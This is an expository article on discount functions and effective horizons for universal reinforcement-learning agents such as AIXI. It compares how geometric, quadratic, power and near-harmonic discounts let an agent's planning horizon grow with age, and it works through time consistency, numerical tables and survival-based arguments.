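# Effective horizons and discounts that look further ahead with age in universal agents

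## What do a discount function and an effective horizon measure?

A discount function is a sequence of weights, one for each time step, by which an agent multiplies its rewards before adding them up. The weights usually shrink with time, so rewards far enough in the future hardly affect the total. The effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead a reward can be and still noticeably affect the total. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, trace the discounted sum to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1937 to model how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. Computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their most common discount gives an agent the same horizon at every age. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised the theoretical agent AIXI,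 proposed weights that make an agent look further ahead as it ages.

### The agent, the environment and AIXI

The setting is general reinforcement learning, which Leike (2016) describes in detail in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step t, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions are motor movements, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might give the rewards. The history is all the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy assigns to each history an action, or probabilities over actions. An environment assigns to each history and action the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The range from 0 to 1 is mostly a convenience, since stretching and shifting a bounded reward scale doesn't change which policies are best.

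Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a Markov environment, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what comes next. Much of it also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning drops both assumptions. Leike justifies this with everyday examples. A shopper in a supermarket cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember them, and a robot that drives off a cliff may not get a second attempt. General reinforcement learning assumes only that the true environment belongs to some countable class, usually the class of all computable environments.

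AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known agent for this setting. It begins by giving every computable environment ν a prior weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν, so simpler environments get more weight. Adding up all the environments with these weights gives a single mixture environment, ξ, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ. As the history grows, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the environments that predicted it well, and at each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under the updated mixture. No computer can run AIXI, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names as the big problem with the idea. Theorists study it as a limiting case, an agent with unlimited computation and very few assumptions. Even this idealized agent may never come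 to act optimally if its prior is badly chosen, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

### From endless rewards to a finite value

If the agent's lifespan isn't fixed in advance, the plain sum of rewards can't rank an agent that earns 1 at every step above one that earns 1 at every hundredth step, because both totals are infinite. Averaging over the first m steps and letting m grow would separate these two, but it fails in other cases. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, and then receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the step at which it acted. With a lifespan of m steps, the best plan is to wait until step m. As m grows, the best step to act gets later without limit, so the agent that is optimal in the limit never acts and earns zero. Weights that shrink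 over time reduce the value of a delayed reward, which makes some finite step the best time to act.

A discount function is a sequence γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … of non-negative numbers that is summable, meaning that its sum is finite. Since no reward exceeds 1, the weighted sum γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … is at most the sum of the weights, so it is finite in every environment. Economists sometimes use weights that are not summable. Lattimore and Hutter can allow these too, but only if they restrict the environments to those whose rewards fall toward zero.

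The weight still to come at step t is the tail sum, Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, require it to stay above zero for ever, so that the agent always has something ahead of it. Leike allows it to reach zero, and the same notation then covers an agent with a fixed lifespan. An invented agent of that sort, with a life of nine steps and weights that add up to 100, keeps the arithmetic short:

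| Time step t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight γₜ | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tail sum Γₜ | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The value of a policy at step t is its expected weighted reward from t onward, divided by the tail sum:

Vₜ = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here E is the expectation given the history so far. Hutter introduced this form in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, to avoid choosing a lifespan in advance. The weights γₖ/Γₜ add up to 1, so the value is a weighted average of future rewards and, like them, lies between 0 and 1.

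Dividing by Γₜ keeps values comparable as the agent ages. If the nine-step agent earns 0.6 at every step, its undivided sum falls from 60 at step 1 to 12 at step 4, while its normalised value stays at 0.6. The division matters more for an agent that lives for ever. Without it, as Hutter observes, the future value tends to zero in every environment for every policy. The gap in value between a very poor agent and an optimal one would then also tend to zero, and a theorem that an agent's value approaches the optimum would hold even for an agent that learned nothing. The division doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because at any given step it scales the sums of all policies by the same positive number and so preserves their ranking.

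### Why the agent keeps to its plan

Each weight belongs to a time step counted from the agent's birth, not to the delay before a reward. γ₄ multiplies the reward at step 4 whether the agent evaluates it at step 1 or step 3. Suppose the nine-step agent knows at step 1 that it will have to choose between a reward of 0.45 at step 3 and a reward of 1 at step 4. It compares 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 with 1 × 5 = 5 and plans to wait. At step 3, the agent divides both products by 30 instead of 100, but the second is still larger, so it waits as planned.

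Nothing in this depends on the weights following a particular formula. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) gives the general condition: the weights that the agent applies to the future at age k must be some positive multiple of the weights it applied to the same dates at the start. Normalised weights meet it, with Γ₁/Γₖ as the multiple. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the ratio between the weights of two dates were different at two ages, one could build a world that offers a reward r at the earlier date or 1 at the later one, set r between the two ratios, and watch the agent change its mind. (Keeping to a plan does not mean ignoring evidence. The plan is a policy, with an action ready for every history that might come up.)

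If the weights moved with the agent, so that the present step always counted 50 and the next one 20, the agent would compare 22.5 with 20 at step 3 and take the smaller reward after all. Weights that move with the agent avoid such reversals in every world only if they are geometric, meaning that each is a fixed fraction of the one before. In the worst case that Lattimore and Hutter describe, the agent always counts exactly two steps, and the reward on offer rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent puts off collecting at every step and never gets any reward.

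### Three measures of reach

The literature measures how far an agent looks in three ways, all of them built from the tail sum.

- The half-mass horizon is the smallest number of steps h after which at most half of the remaining weight is still ahead, that is, Γₜ₊ₕ ≤ ½Γₜ. Hutter uses the name "effective horizon" for this one.
- The ε-horizon, Hₜ(ε), puts any chosen share ε in place of the half: it is the smallest h for which Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ ≤ ε. This is Leike's definition. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* the number in the brackets is the share already covered, so a 0.9 there corresponds, give or take a step, to an ε of 0.1.
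- The quasi-horizon is the ratio Γₜ/γₜ. It is the number of steps for which the remaining weight would last if every step used up as much as the present one.

For the nine-step agent at step 1, the half-mass horizon is 1, the ε-horizon for ε = 0.1 is 5, and the quasi-horizon is 2. At step 2, these measures are 2, 6 and 2.5. The agent looks a little further ahead at step 2 only because of the shape of the weights.

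Unlike the other horizons, the quasi-horizon can be calculated directly, without searching for the step at which a threshold falls. In the equation that relates one step's value to the next, a quasi-horizon of q means that the present reward makes up a share 1/q of the value and everything later makes up the remaining 1 − 1/q. If q is 4, for example, the present reward makes up a quarter of the value. However, the quasi-horizon depends heavily on a single weight. Over steps 3, 4 and 5 of the table, it goes from 3 to 4 and back to 3, while the half-mass horizon stays at 2. For smooth sequences, the two usually grow together, though not always at the same rate.

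The ε-horizon earns its name through a short argument, which Leike gives as a lemma. Let m = t + Hₜ(ε) be the first step beyond the horizon. The rewards from m onward contribute

(1/Γₜ) · E[γₘrₘ + γₘ₊₁rₘ₊₁ + …]

to the value at t. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so this contribution lies between 0 and Γₘ/Γₜ, and by the definition of the horizon Γₘ/Γₜ is at most ε. Seen from step 1, then, the nine-step agent's rewards from step 6 onward can change its value by at most 10/100 = 0.1, whether they turn out to be all ones or all zeros. It follows that two policies which act alike up to the ε-horizon have values within ε of each other in every environment. An agent content to come within ε of the best value can stop planning there.

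The horizon depends only on the weights, and it limits how much the distant future can matter to the agent. An agent with a horizon of a thousand steps may still be unable to predict what will happen in ten. AIXI's expected sum also includes the rewards beyond the horizon, and they can decide between two actions whose nearer consequences are almost equally good. Each share is a fraction of the weight that remains, so although the nine-step agent has only 6 of its original 100 units left at step 7, its value still ranges from 0 to 1, and its horizons measure how fast those 6 units run out.

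### What it means to learn to act optimally

Let V*ₜ be the highest value any policy could achieve in the true environment from the current history onward. The gap V*ₜ − Vₜ measures how much an agent loses by not knowing that environment. Researchers have defined several ways the gap might vanish as t grows, and each must hold in every environment of the class.

Lattimore and Hutter introduced strong and weak asymptotic optimality for deterministic environments, and Leike states both for stochastic environments. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap converges to zero with probability 1 along the history the policy produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far converges to zero with probability 1. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided they take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's time. Asymptotic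 optimality in mean requires the expected gap to converge to zero. Large gaps may still recur in a single history, provided the probability of one at any given step converges to zero. Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two.

In Hutter's 2002 theorem for discounted value, the older term "self-optimizing" means that a policy's value converges to the optimum in every environment of the class whatever actions came before, including actions that another policy chose. Kim and Lee show that their proposed agent, AIQI, is not self-optimizing, although it is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that its gap from the optimum eventually stays at or below ε on the history its own actions produce.

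All of these definitions compare the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position. Once an agent has fallen into an inescapable trap, every policy does equally badly from there, so the agent counts as optimal, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) states explicitly. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. The reason, as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) explains, is that when a class contains many environments with different traps, no agent can guarantee a bounded total loss against the best policy, so one can only ask it to make the best of whatever situation it ends up in.

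## How far ahead does each discount look?

A discount's horizon at step t is the smallest h for which the ratio of tail sums Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ falls to the chosen share. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the horizon, because the constant cancels in the ratio. Hutter tabulated the results for five discounts in 2006, and Leike's thesis includes a sixth. They appear here in order of eventual horizon, shortest first.

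### A fixed lifetime and a fixed factor

The simplest discount gives weight 1 to each of the first m steps and 0 to every later step. At step t, the remaining weight is Γₜ = m − t + 1, which is also the quasi-horizon because the current step has weight 1. Half of the remaining weight is gone after (m − t + 1)/2 steps, and all but a share ε of it after (1 − ε)(m − t + 1) steps, both rounded up. These horizons shrink as the agent ages. With a lifetime of 20,000 steps, the half-mass horizon is 9,951 steps at step 100 and 5,001 at step 10,000.

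The geometric discount has weights γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Its tail is a geometric series:

Γₜ = γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + … = γᵗ/(1 − γ)

Dividing Γₜ₊ₕ by Γₜ leaves γʰ, which doesn't depend on the age t, so the horizon is the same at every age. The ε-horizon is the smallest whole number h for which γʰ ≤ ε, which is ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ) rounded up. For γ = 0.95, the half-mass horizon is 14 steps (13.5 before rounding), the 1% horizon is 90, and the quasi-horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 20. Raising γ lengthens all three.

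The introduction to Hutter's 2006 paper incorrectly gives the effective horizon as about ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.95, that would be a twentieth of a step. This expression also shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, whereas Hutter correctly states in the same introduction that the horizon goes to infinity. The paper's table gives the correct formula, ln 2/ln(1/γ).

### A horizon that grows like the square root of age

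The weights e^(−√t)/√t fall more slowly than any geometric sequence and faster than any power of t. Their tail sum has no simple closed form, but the weights fall smoothly enough for an integral to come close. The derivative of −2e^(−√x) is e^(−√x)/√x, so the area under the curve from t onward is 2e^(−√t), and

Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ ≈ e^(√t − √(t+h))

For this to fall to ε, √(t+h) has to exceed √t by ln(1/ε). Squaring both sides of √(t+h) = √t + ln(1/ε) and subtracting t gives the horizon:

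h ≈ 2√t · ln(1/ε) + ln²(1/ε)

At age 100, the effective horizon is about 14 steps for a tolerance of one half and 113 steps for a tolerance of 1%. At age 10,000, it is about 139 and 942 steps. The quasi-horizon is about 2√t, so it grows from 20 to 200 steps between those ages.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) give the right tail sum in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, but they omit the factor of 2 from the first term of the horizon, which they write as √t · ln(1/ε) + ln²(1/ε). Leike's thesis has the same formula. At age 100, this formula gives a 1% horizon of 67 steps, but more than 5% of the weight is still to come at that point. The error does not affect their theorems, which need only a horizon that grows without bound and more slowly than age.

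### Horizons proportional to age

Hutter uses the name "quadratic" for weights of 1/t² and also for 1/(t(t+1)), which is nearly the same sequence and much easier to add up. Each of the latter weights is a difference of two fractions, 1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t − 1/(t+1), so in the tail sum everything after the first fraction cancels:

Γₜ = (1/t − 1/(t+1)) + (1/(t+1) − 1/(t+2)) + … = 1/t

The share left after h steps is therefore t/(t+h). It reaches one half when h is t, and ε when h is t(1/ε − 1), so the 1% horizon is 99t. The quasi-horizon is t + 1. If a step is a day, an agent that is 100 days old gives half of its remaining weight to the next 100 days and 1% to the days from day 10,000 onward.

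These figures depend slightly on the definition. Leike and colleagues require the remaining share to be strictly below ε, which makes the half-mass horizon t + 1 instead of t. For any discount with positive weights, this choice shifts a horizon by at most one step.

The general power discount has weights t^(−a) with a above 1. Comparison with an integral gives Γₜ ≈ t^(1−a)/(a − 1), and the constant a − 1 cancels in the ratio:

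Γₜ₊ₕ/Γₜ ≈ (t/(t+h))^(a−1)

Setting this equal to one half gives a half-mass horizon of about (2^(1/(a−1)) − 1)t. The ε-horizon has 1/ε in place of the 2, and the quasi-horizon is about t/(a − 1). The half-mass horizon is 0.41t for a = 3, t for a = 2, 3t for a = 1.5, and 1,023t for a = 1.1.

The horizon is proportional to age because the remaining share of the weight depends only on how many times older the agent has become. Each time its age doubles, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000, a fraction 2^(1−a) of the weight remains. For a = 1.5, that fraction is about 71%, so half the weight remains after two doublings. Starting from age t, the agent is then 4t steps old, and 3t steps have passed.

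### Where the weights stop adding up

The horizon grows without limit as a decreases towards 1, and at a = 1 the tail sum used to measure it is infinite. This is because the terms 1/t, from 1/3 onwards, can be grouped into blocks that each add up to more than one half, with each block twice as long as the one before. The first block is 1/3 + 1/4, the second is 1/5 to 1/8, and the blocks continue forever, so the total exceeds any bound.

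The same grouping shows that the weights have a finite total for any exponent a above 1. The block from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 contains 2ⁿ weights, none larger than 2^(−an), so it adds at most 2^(n(1−a)). These bounds form a geometric series with ratio 2^(1−a), which is below 1, so the series converges.

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) sets the same boundary, with conditions that exclude 1/(1+h) and allow h^(−p) for every p above 1. The paper considers an agent whose episode ends at a random time and who tries to maximize its total reward before then. The agent's expected total equals a discounted sum over an endless future, in which the weight of step h is the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. Those probabilities add up to the expected length of the episode, so the weights are summable exactly when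 that length is finite.

On this reading, the quasi-horizon is the expected number of steps remaining, including the present one, for an agent that has reached step t. With γ = 0.95, the agent has a 5% chance of stopping after each step, so its expected number of remaining steps is always 20. Under the quadratic discount, the expected number at step t is t + 1, so it grows as the episode continues.

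Some summable weights shrink faster than 1/t but more slowly than 1/t^a for every a above 1. Dividing 1/t by ln t isn't enough to make the sum finite, since it still grows without bound, like ln ln t, but dividing by ln² t is. Hutter's near-harmonic discount uses the weights 1/(t ln² t), starting at t = 2 because ln 1 is zero. Its tail sum is about 1/ln t, so the share remaining after h steps is about ln t/ln(t+h). This share falls to one half when the logarithm of the agent's age doubles, which happens when its age is squared, so the half-mass horizon is roughly t². The ε-horizon is roughly t^(1/ε), which makes the 1% horizon of an agent aged 100 about 10²⁰⁰ steps.

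The quasi-horizon of this discount is about t ln t, or 461 steps at age 100. The weights in those steps are so far below the present one that 73% of the weight remaining at age 100 still lies beyond them. The share left after one quasi-horizon is 36% for the geometric discount with γ = 0.95 and just under half for the quadratic. When the weights fall this slowly, the half-mass horizon is a safer guide for comparing how far ahead two agents look.

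No summable discount decays more slowly than all the others. Given any discount with positive weights, replace each weight γₜ by γₜ/√Γₜ. Since Γₜ tends to zero, the new weights eventually exceed the old ones by any factor one likes. They are still summable, because

√Γₜ − √Γₜ₊₁ = γₜ/(√Γₜ + √Γₜ₊₁) ≥ γₜ/(2√Γₜ)

and adding this up from t onward shows that the new tail sum is at most 2√Γₜ. Where the weights fall smoothly, the new tail sum roughly follows the square root of the old one, so it halves in the time that the old one took to fall to a quarter. Applied to the quadratic discount, the change gives weights close to t^(−1.5) and raises the half-mass horizon from t to about 3t. Applied to the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, it gives another geometric discount, with γ of about 0.975. The horizon doubles but still doesn't grow with age.

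### The six discounts at two ages

The table uses a lifetime of 20,000 steps for the first row. Entries marked ≈ come from the approximations above.

| Discount | Half-mass horizon, age 100 | Half-mass horizon, age 10,000 | 1% horizon, age 100 | 1% horizon, age 10,000 | Quasi-horizon, age 100 | Quasi-horizon, age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 20,000 | 9,951 | 5,001 | 19,702 | 9,901 | 19,901 | 10,001 |
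| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 14 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Square-root, e^(−√t)/√t | ≈14 | ≈139 | ≈113 | ≈942 | ≈20 | ≈200 |
| Quadratic, 1/(t(t+1)) | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 990,000 | 101 | 10,001 |
| Power, t^(−1.5) | ≈300 | ≈30,000 | ≈10⁶ | ≈10⁸ | ≈200 | ≈20,000 |
| Near-harmonic, 1/(t ln² t) | ≈10⁴ | ≈10⁸ | ≈10²⁰⁰ | ≈10⁴⁰⁰ | ≈461 | ≈92,100 |

The geometric and square-root agents look about equally far ahead at age 100, but at age 10,000 the square-root agent looks about ten times as far ahead as the geometric agent.

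The choice of share also matters much more for some discounts than for others. Under geometric discounting, the 1% horizon is less than seven times the half-mass horizon, so either number gives a fair idea of the agent's reach. Under the quadratic discount, the 1% horizon is 99 times as long as the half-mass horizon, and under t^(−1.5) it is more than 3,000 times as long. A quadratic agent places half its weight within a horizon equal to its age, but it may need to plan for a hundred times its age to come within 1% of the best value.

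### A discount factor that rises on a schedule

Programmers of learning agents usually think in terms of a discount factor between one step and the next, and a growing horizon has a simple description in those terms. In the weighted sum behind Vₜ, separate the first reward from the rest. The later terms, γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …, add up to Γₜ₊₁Vₜ₊₁. Therefore

Vₜ = (γₜ/Γₜ) rₜ + (Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ) Vₜ₊₁

In an uncertain environment, one takes the expectation of the right-hand side. The two coefficients add up to 1, so today's value is an average of the present reward and tomorrow's value. For the geometric discount the equation becomes Vₜ = (1 − γ)rₜ + γVₜ₊₁, with the same factor at every step. For the quadratic discount it is

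Vₜ = (1/(t+1)) rₜ + (t/(t+1)) Vₜ₊₁

The factor on the future is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4. By age 100 it is about 0.990, and by age 10,000 it is 0.9999. Multiplying the factors for h consecutive steps gives t/(t+1) × (t+1)/(t+2) × … = t/(t+h), the same remaining share as before. A quadratic agent is an ordinary discounting agent whose factor rises towards 1 on a schedule fixed from the start.

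Mandal and colleagues divide by the present weight instead of the tail sum, which gives a slightly different factor. Their recursion adds the full present reward to γₜ₊₁/γₜ times the next value, and for the quadratic discount that ratio is t/(t+2). Both versions describe the same preferences, but dividing by the present weight makes a constant reward of 1 worth t + 1 at step t, so values rise as the agent ages even when nothing in its world improves. For the geometric discount, the two factors are equal.

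The normalised factor is 1 minus the reciprocal of the quasi-horizon, so it is about 1 − 1/(2√t) for the square-root discount and about 1 − (a − 1)/t for a power discount. With a fixed lifetime, the factor falls with age instead, reaching zero at the last step. Hutter proves that the factor tends to 1 exactly when the share of the remaining weight within any fixed number of steps tends to zero, in which case the half-mass horizon tends to infinity.

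The factor can't approach 1 arbitrarily fast, though. If it were 1 − 1/t² from step 2 onward, the product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… would never fall below one half. Half of the weight would then always remain, but the tail sum of a summable sequence must tend to zero. So no discount has a quasi-horizon of t² at every age. A factor of 1 − 1/(t ln t) approaches 1 just slowly enough for the tail sum to tend to zero, which is why the near-harmonic discount can have a half-mass horizon near t² while its quasi-horizon grows only a little faster than age.

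### Why resetting a geometric factor is different

Hutter remarks that an agent can't adapt γ to its age consistently, which is a problem for any attempt to get the same effect by giving an agent a geometric discount and raising γ every year. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that picks a new factor at each step and applies it to its whole future. Suppose such an agent will have to choose between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. At step 0 its factor is 0.95, so the rewards are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait. At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75, so the rewards are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it now intends to take the 100.

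The agent also changes its plan if it becomes more patient. With a discount factor of 0.75 at step 0, it values the two rewards at 42.2 and 34.8 and plans to take the first. With a factor of 0.95 at step 1, it values them at 90.3 and 94.3 and wants to wait for the second.

A quadratic agent gives the rewards at steps 3 and 4 weights of 1/12 and 1/20, so it prefers the 100 at every step up to the choice. If the same two rewards were on offer at steps 103 and 104 instead, the later weight would be 103/105 of the earlier one, and the agent would wait for the 110. At step 1 it would already plan to wait, because it is patient about trade-offs between distant dates from the start, and ageing changes only which dates are near.

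The resetting agent does not anticipate that its patience will grow. Suppose that at each age t it adopts the quadratic agent's current factor, t/(t+1), and applies it to all future steps. At age 100, both agents give the present reward the same share of the total weight, 1/101. But the quadratic agent expects the factor to keep rising, so about 9% of its weight lies beyond the next 1,000 steps. The resetting agent multiplies by 100/101 at every step, which leaves about 0.005% beyond that point. Its 1% horizon is 463 steps, compared with 9,900 for the quadratic agent.

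An agent that knows its weights will change can plan around its later selves, though it may have to accept less reward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example in which the agent can take a sure option worth 8 by its present weights or start on a path that could be worth 9. Its next self will have different weights and will leave that path for an outcome the present self values at only 5, so the agent should take the 8. Such an agent is playing a game against its future selves, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that the game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single self would gain by departing. There may be several equilibria, with different rewards. Even the first move can be hard to find. Gan and colleagues show that deciding whether a given first action belongs to some equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial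 time in every case. An optimal policy for the same kind of problem can be computed in polynomial time if the discount factor is constant.

Small inconsistencies in discounting matter less. Lattimore and Hutter also bound the loss to an agent that ignores that its weights change and follows whichever plan looks best at each step. Measured by the agent's original weights, the loss is small whenever the weight sequences it uses over time differ little in total. Rounding errors in a computer's stored discount weights therefore cause little loss.

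## Why let the horizon grow with age?

Hutter designed AIXI to have no settings that need tuning. When he introduced the agent in 2000, he described its horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice left. He returned to that choice several times up to 2007 and didn't always reach the same answer.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considers ways to set an agent's horizon. A fixed lifetime of m steps suits an agent that will run for m steps, but people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does, so m isn't known at the start. A geometric discount doesn't require m, but it has its own time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps, and someone has to choose γ. Hutter added in 2006 that every fixed horizon is too short for some task. A horizon of five, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

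Suppose an agent gets one chance to give up a steady reward of 0.5 per step, earn nothing for N steps, and then earn 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.95, the agent accepts only if 0.95^N is above one half, so it refuses any wait longer than 13 steps, however old it is. Raising γ to 0.999 only moves the limit to 692 steps. A quadratic agent of age t accepts if t/(t + N) is above one half, which means that N must be less than t. It would refuse a wait of 1,000 steps at age 100 but accept it at age 1,001.

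One of Hutter's own examples suggests that the choice of lifetime m can matter a great deal, even when m is enormous. In 2003 he left open the possibility that the exact choice hardly matters as long as m is large and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16). In the example, an agent that works for s days without reward can then take s² days of holiday, with a reward of 1 each day. Its best plan for a life of m days is to do all the work first, for about √m days, and spend the rest on holiday. If m is 2^(2^16), the agent works for about 2^32768 days, a number with nearly ten thousand digits, before its first reward, and if m is infinite, it never stops working.

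Shrinking weights prevent this. Suppose the agent can take only one holiday. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.95, it works 7 days for 49 days off, whatever its age. With a quadratic discount, it works 2 days for 4 days off if the opportunity first comes on day 1, and 131 days for 17,161 days off if it first comes on day 1,000.

### A discount without a unit of time

The ratio between two geometric weights depends on the difference between their times. With γ = 0.95, a reward at time 20 counts about 60% as much as one at time 10. If each step is divided into ten, the two rewards are 100 steps apart, and the later one counts only 0.6% as much as the earlier one. With weights of 1/t², the ratio depends only on the ratio of the times. A reward at time 20 counts a quarter as much as one at time 10, and this is still true when the steps are divided and the times become 200 and 100.

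Suppose that a step lasts one second, and that an engineer speeds the agent up to ten steps per second without touching its discount formula. The half-mass horizons, in seconds, change as follows:

| Seconds since birth | Geometric (γ = 0.95), 1-second steps | Geometric, 0.1-second steps | Quadratic, 1-second steps | Quadratic, 0.1-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 14 | 1.4 | 100 | 99.1 |
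| 9,999 | 14 | 1.4 | 10,000 | 9,999.1 |

The geometric agent permanently loses nine-tenths of its foresight unless the engineer changes γ to about 0.9949, while the quadratic agent hardly changes after its first minute or two.

At birth, though, the quadratic agent changes as much as the geometric one. It always puts half of its weight on its first step, even if that step lasts only a tenth of a second. The formula 1/t² has no unit of time, but its total weight is infinite if t can get arbitrarily close to zero, so the length of the first step has to serve as the unit. Hutter's claim that the quadratic discount introduces no artificial time scale is therefore false for newborn agents, although it is very nearly true for old ones.

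Hutter's 2006 paper recommends the discount 1/k² because it needs no preset time scale and gives a horizon proportional to age. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* favours power discounting for much the same reason. In 2007, while trying to define machine intelligence formally, Hutter and Shane Legg also judged the quadratic discount more promising than the geometric one. They then proposed the simpler approach of using no discount and considering only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant because the environment can then favour early or late rewards, but they point out that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent adjust how short-sighted it is.

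Growing horizons are still not standard, even in work on universal agents. For example, Kim and Lee (2026) prove their results for geometric discounts and extend them only to discounts that fall faster. Both kinds of discount keep the horizon bounded.

### Do people plan this way?

Hutter supports the age-proportional horizon by remarking that people k years old seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead. He made this remark in 2000, 2003 and 2006, without citing data. Lattimore and Hutter also mention that humans become less short-sighted with age.

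Taken literally, the remark sets only an upper limit, and the horizons older people report in surveys fall well within it. Gladstone and Hundtofte (2023), in *A lack of financial planning predicts increased mortality risk*, used surveys that asked about 11,000 people in the United States and a similar number in England which period mattered most when they planned their saving and spending. The most common answer was "the next few years". Only 8.9% of the Americans and 6.8% of the English chose a period longer than ten years. A sixty-year-old with a horizon of sixty years would be very unusual, although the question covered only money and asked for the most important period rather than the longest.

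If horizons grow in proportion to age, older adults should also be much more willing to wait for rewards. With weights of 1/t² and t in years, a delay of one year reduces a reward's value by about 9% at age 20 and by about 3% at age 60. In *Aging and Economic Preferences*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023) pooled data from more than 115,000 participants in experiments that offered a choice between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Discounting fell with age, but the correlation was only −0.04, which they judged too small to matter in practice.

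The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* reports that people discount the future less as they grow from childhood into young adulthood, but that the evidence on later life is mixed. In *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age*, discounting was highest among children and older adults, although only the middle-aged and oldest groups differed significantly from each other. Human planning therefore gives little support to a horizon that keeps growing with age. That may not matter much for AIXI, since people expect to die within a known span and Hutter's agent may be immortal.

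### Survival as evidence

A better argument for growing horizons treats the discount as the chance of still being alive to collect a reward. An agent that survives each step with a known probability γ should use geometric weights. But because it is certain of γ, it never revises its estimate of the danger, however long it survives. With γ = 0.95, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 5 × 10⁻²³, yet if it does survive them, it still expects to live for only 20 more.

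In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens when the danger is constant but unknown. Let λ be the hazard rate, the risk of death per unit of time, so that the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). The agent doesn't know λ, and before it starts it assigns the possible values a probability density. One convenient choice is λe^(−λ), which statisticians call a Gamma(2,1) distribution. The agent's overall chance of surviving to time t is then an average over all hazard rates:

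S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · λe^(−λ) dλ = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−(1+t)λ) dλ = 1/(1+t)²

At times 0, 1, 2 and so on, this gives 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, which are exactly Hutter's quadratic weights.

Surviving also gives the agent evidence about λ. By Bayes' rule, the density of λ after surviving to time t is proportional to λe^(−(1+t)λ), which has a mean of 2/(1+t). The estimated hazard falls from 2 at the start to 0.2 at time 9 and 0.02 at time 99. The expected remaining lifetime is the area under S from t onward divided by S(t), which is 1 + t, so it rises from 1 to 10 to 100 at the same times. An agent that has survived a long time has good reason to think it is fairly safe, and so to plan further ahead.

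Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat the general case of a Gamma(a, b) prior, for which the survival probability is 1/(1 + t/b)^a and the estimated hazard is a/(b + t). They prove that bounded rewards have a finite value when a is above 1, and that the value can be infinite otherwise. Power discounts have the same boundary. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) recounts Sozou's result that an exponential prior, for which a is 1, leads to the hyperbolic discount that psychologists often use to describe human choices. The value can be infinite in this case because the agent gives so much probability to tiny hazard rates that its expected lifetime is infinite.

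Hyperbolic discounters are known for changing their plans, but an agent that learns about its hazard rate doesn't have to. When the agent with the Gamma(2,1) prior survives to time 3, the weights of all later dates rise by the same factor, 16, so it has no reason to change its plans. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves more generally that uncertainty about how long one will live doesn't cause such changes, as long as the person updates by Bayes' rule and any remaining preference for early rewards is exponential.

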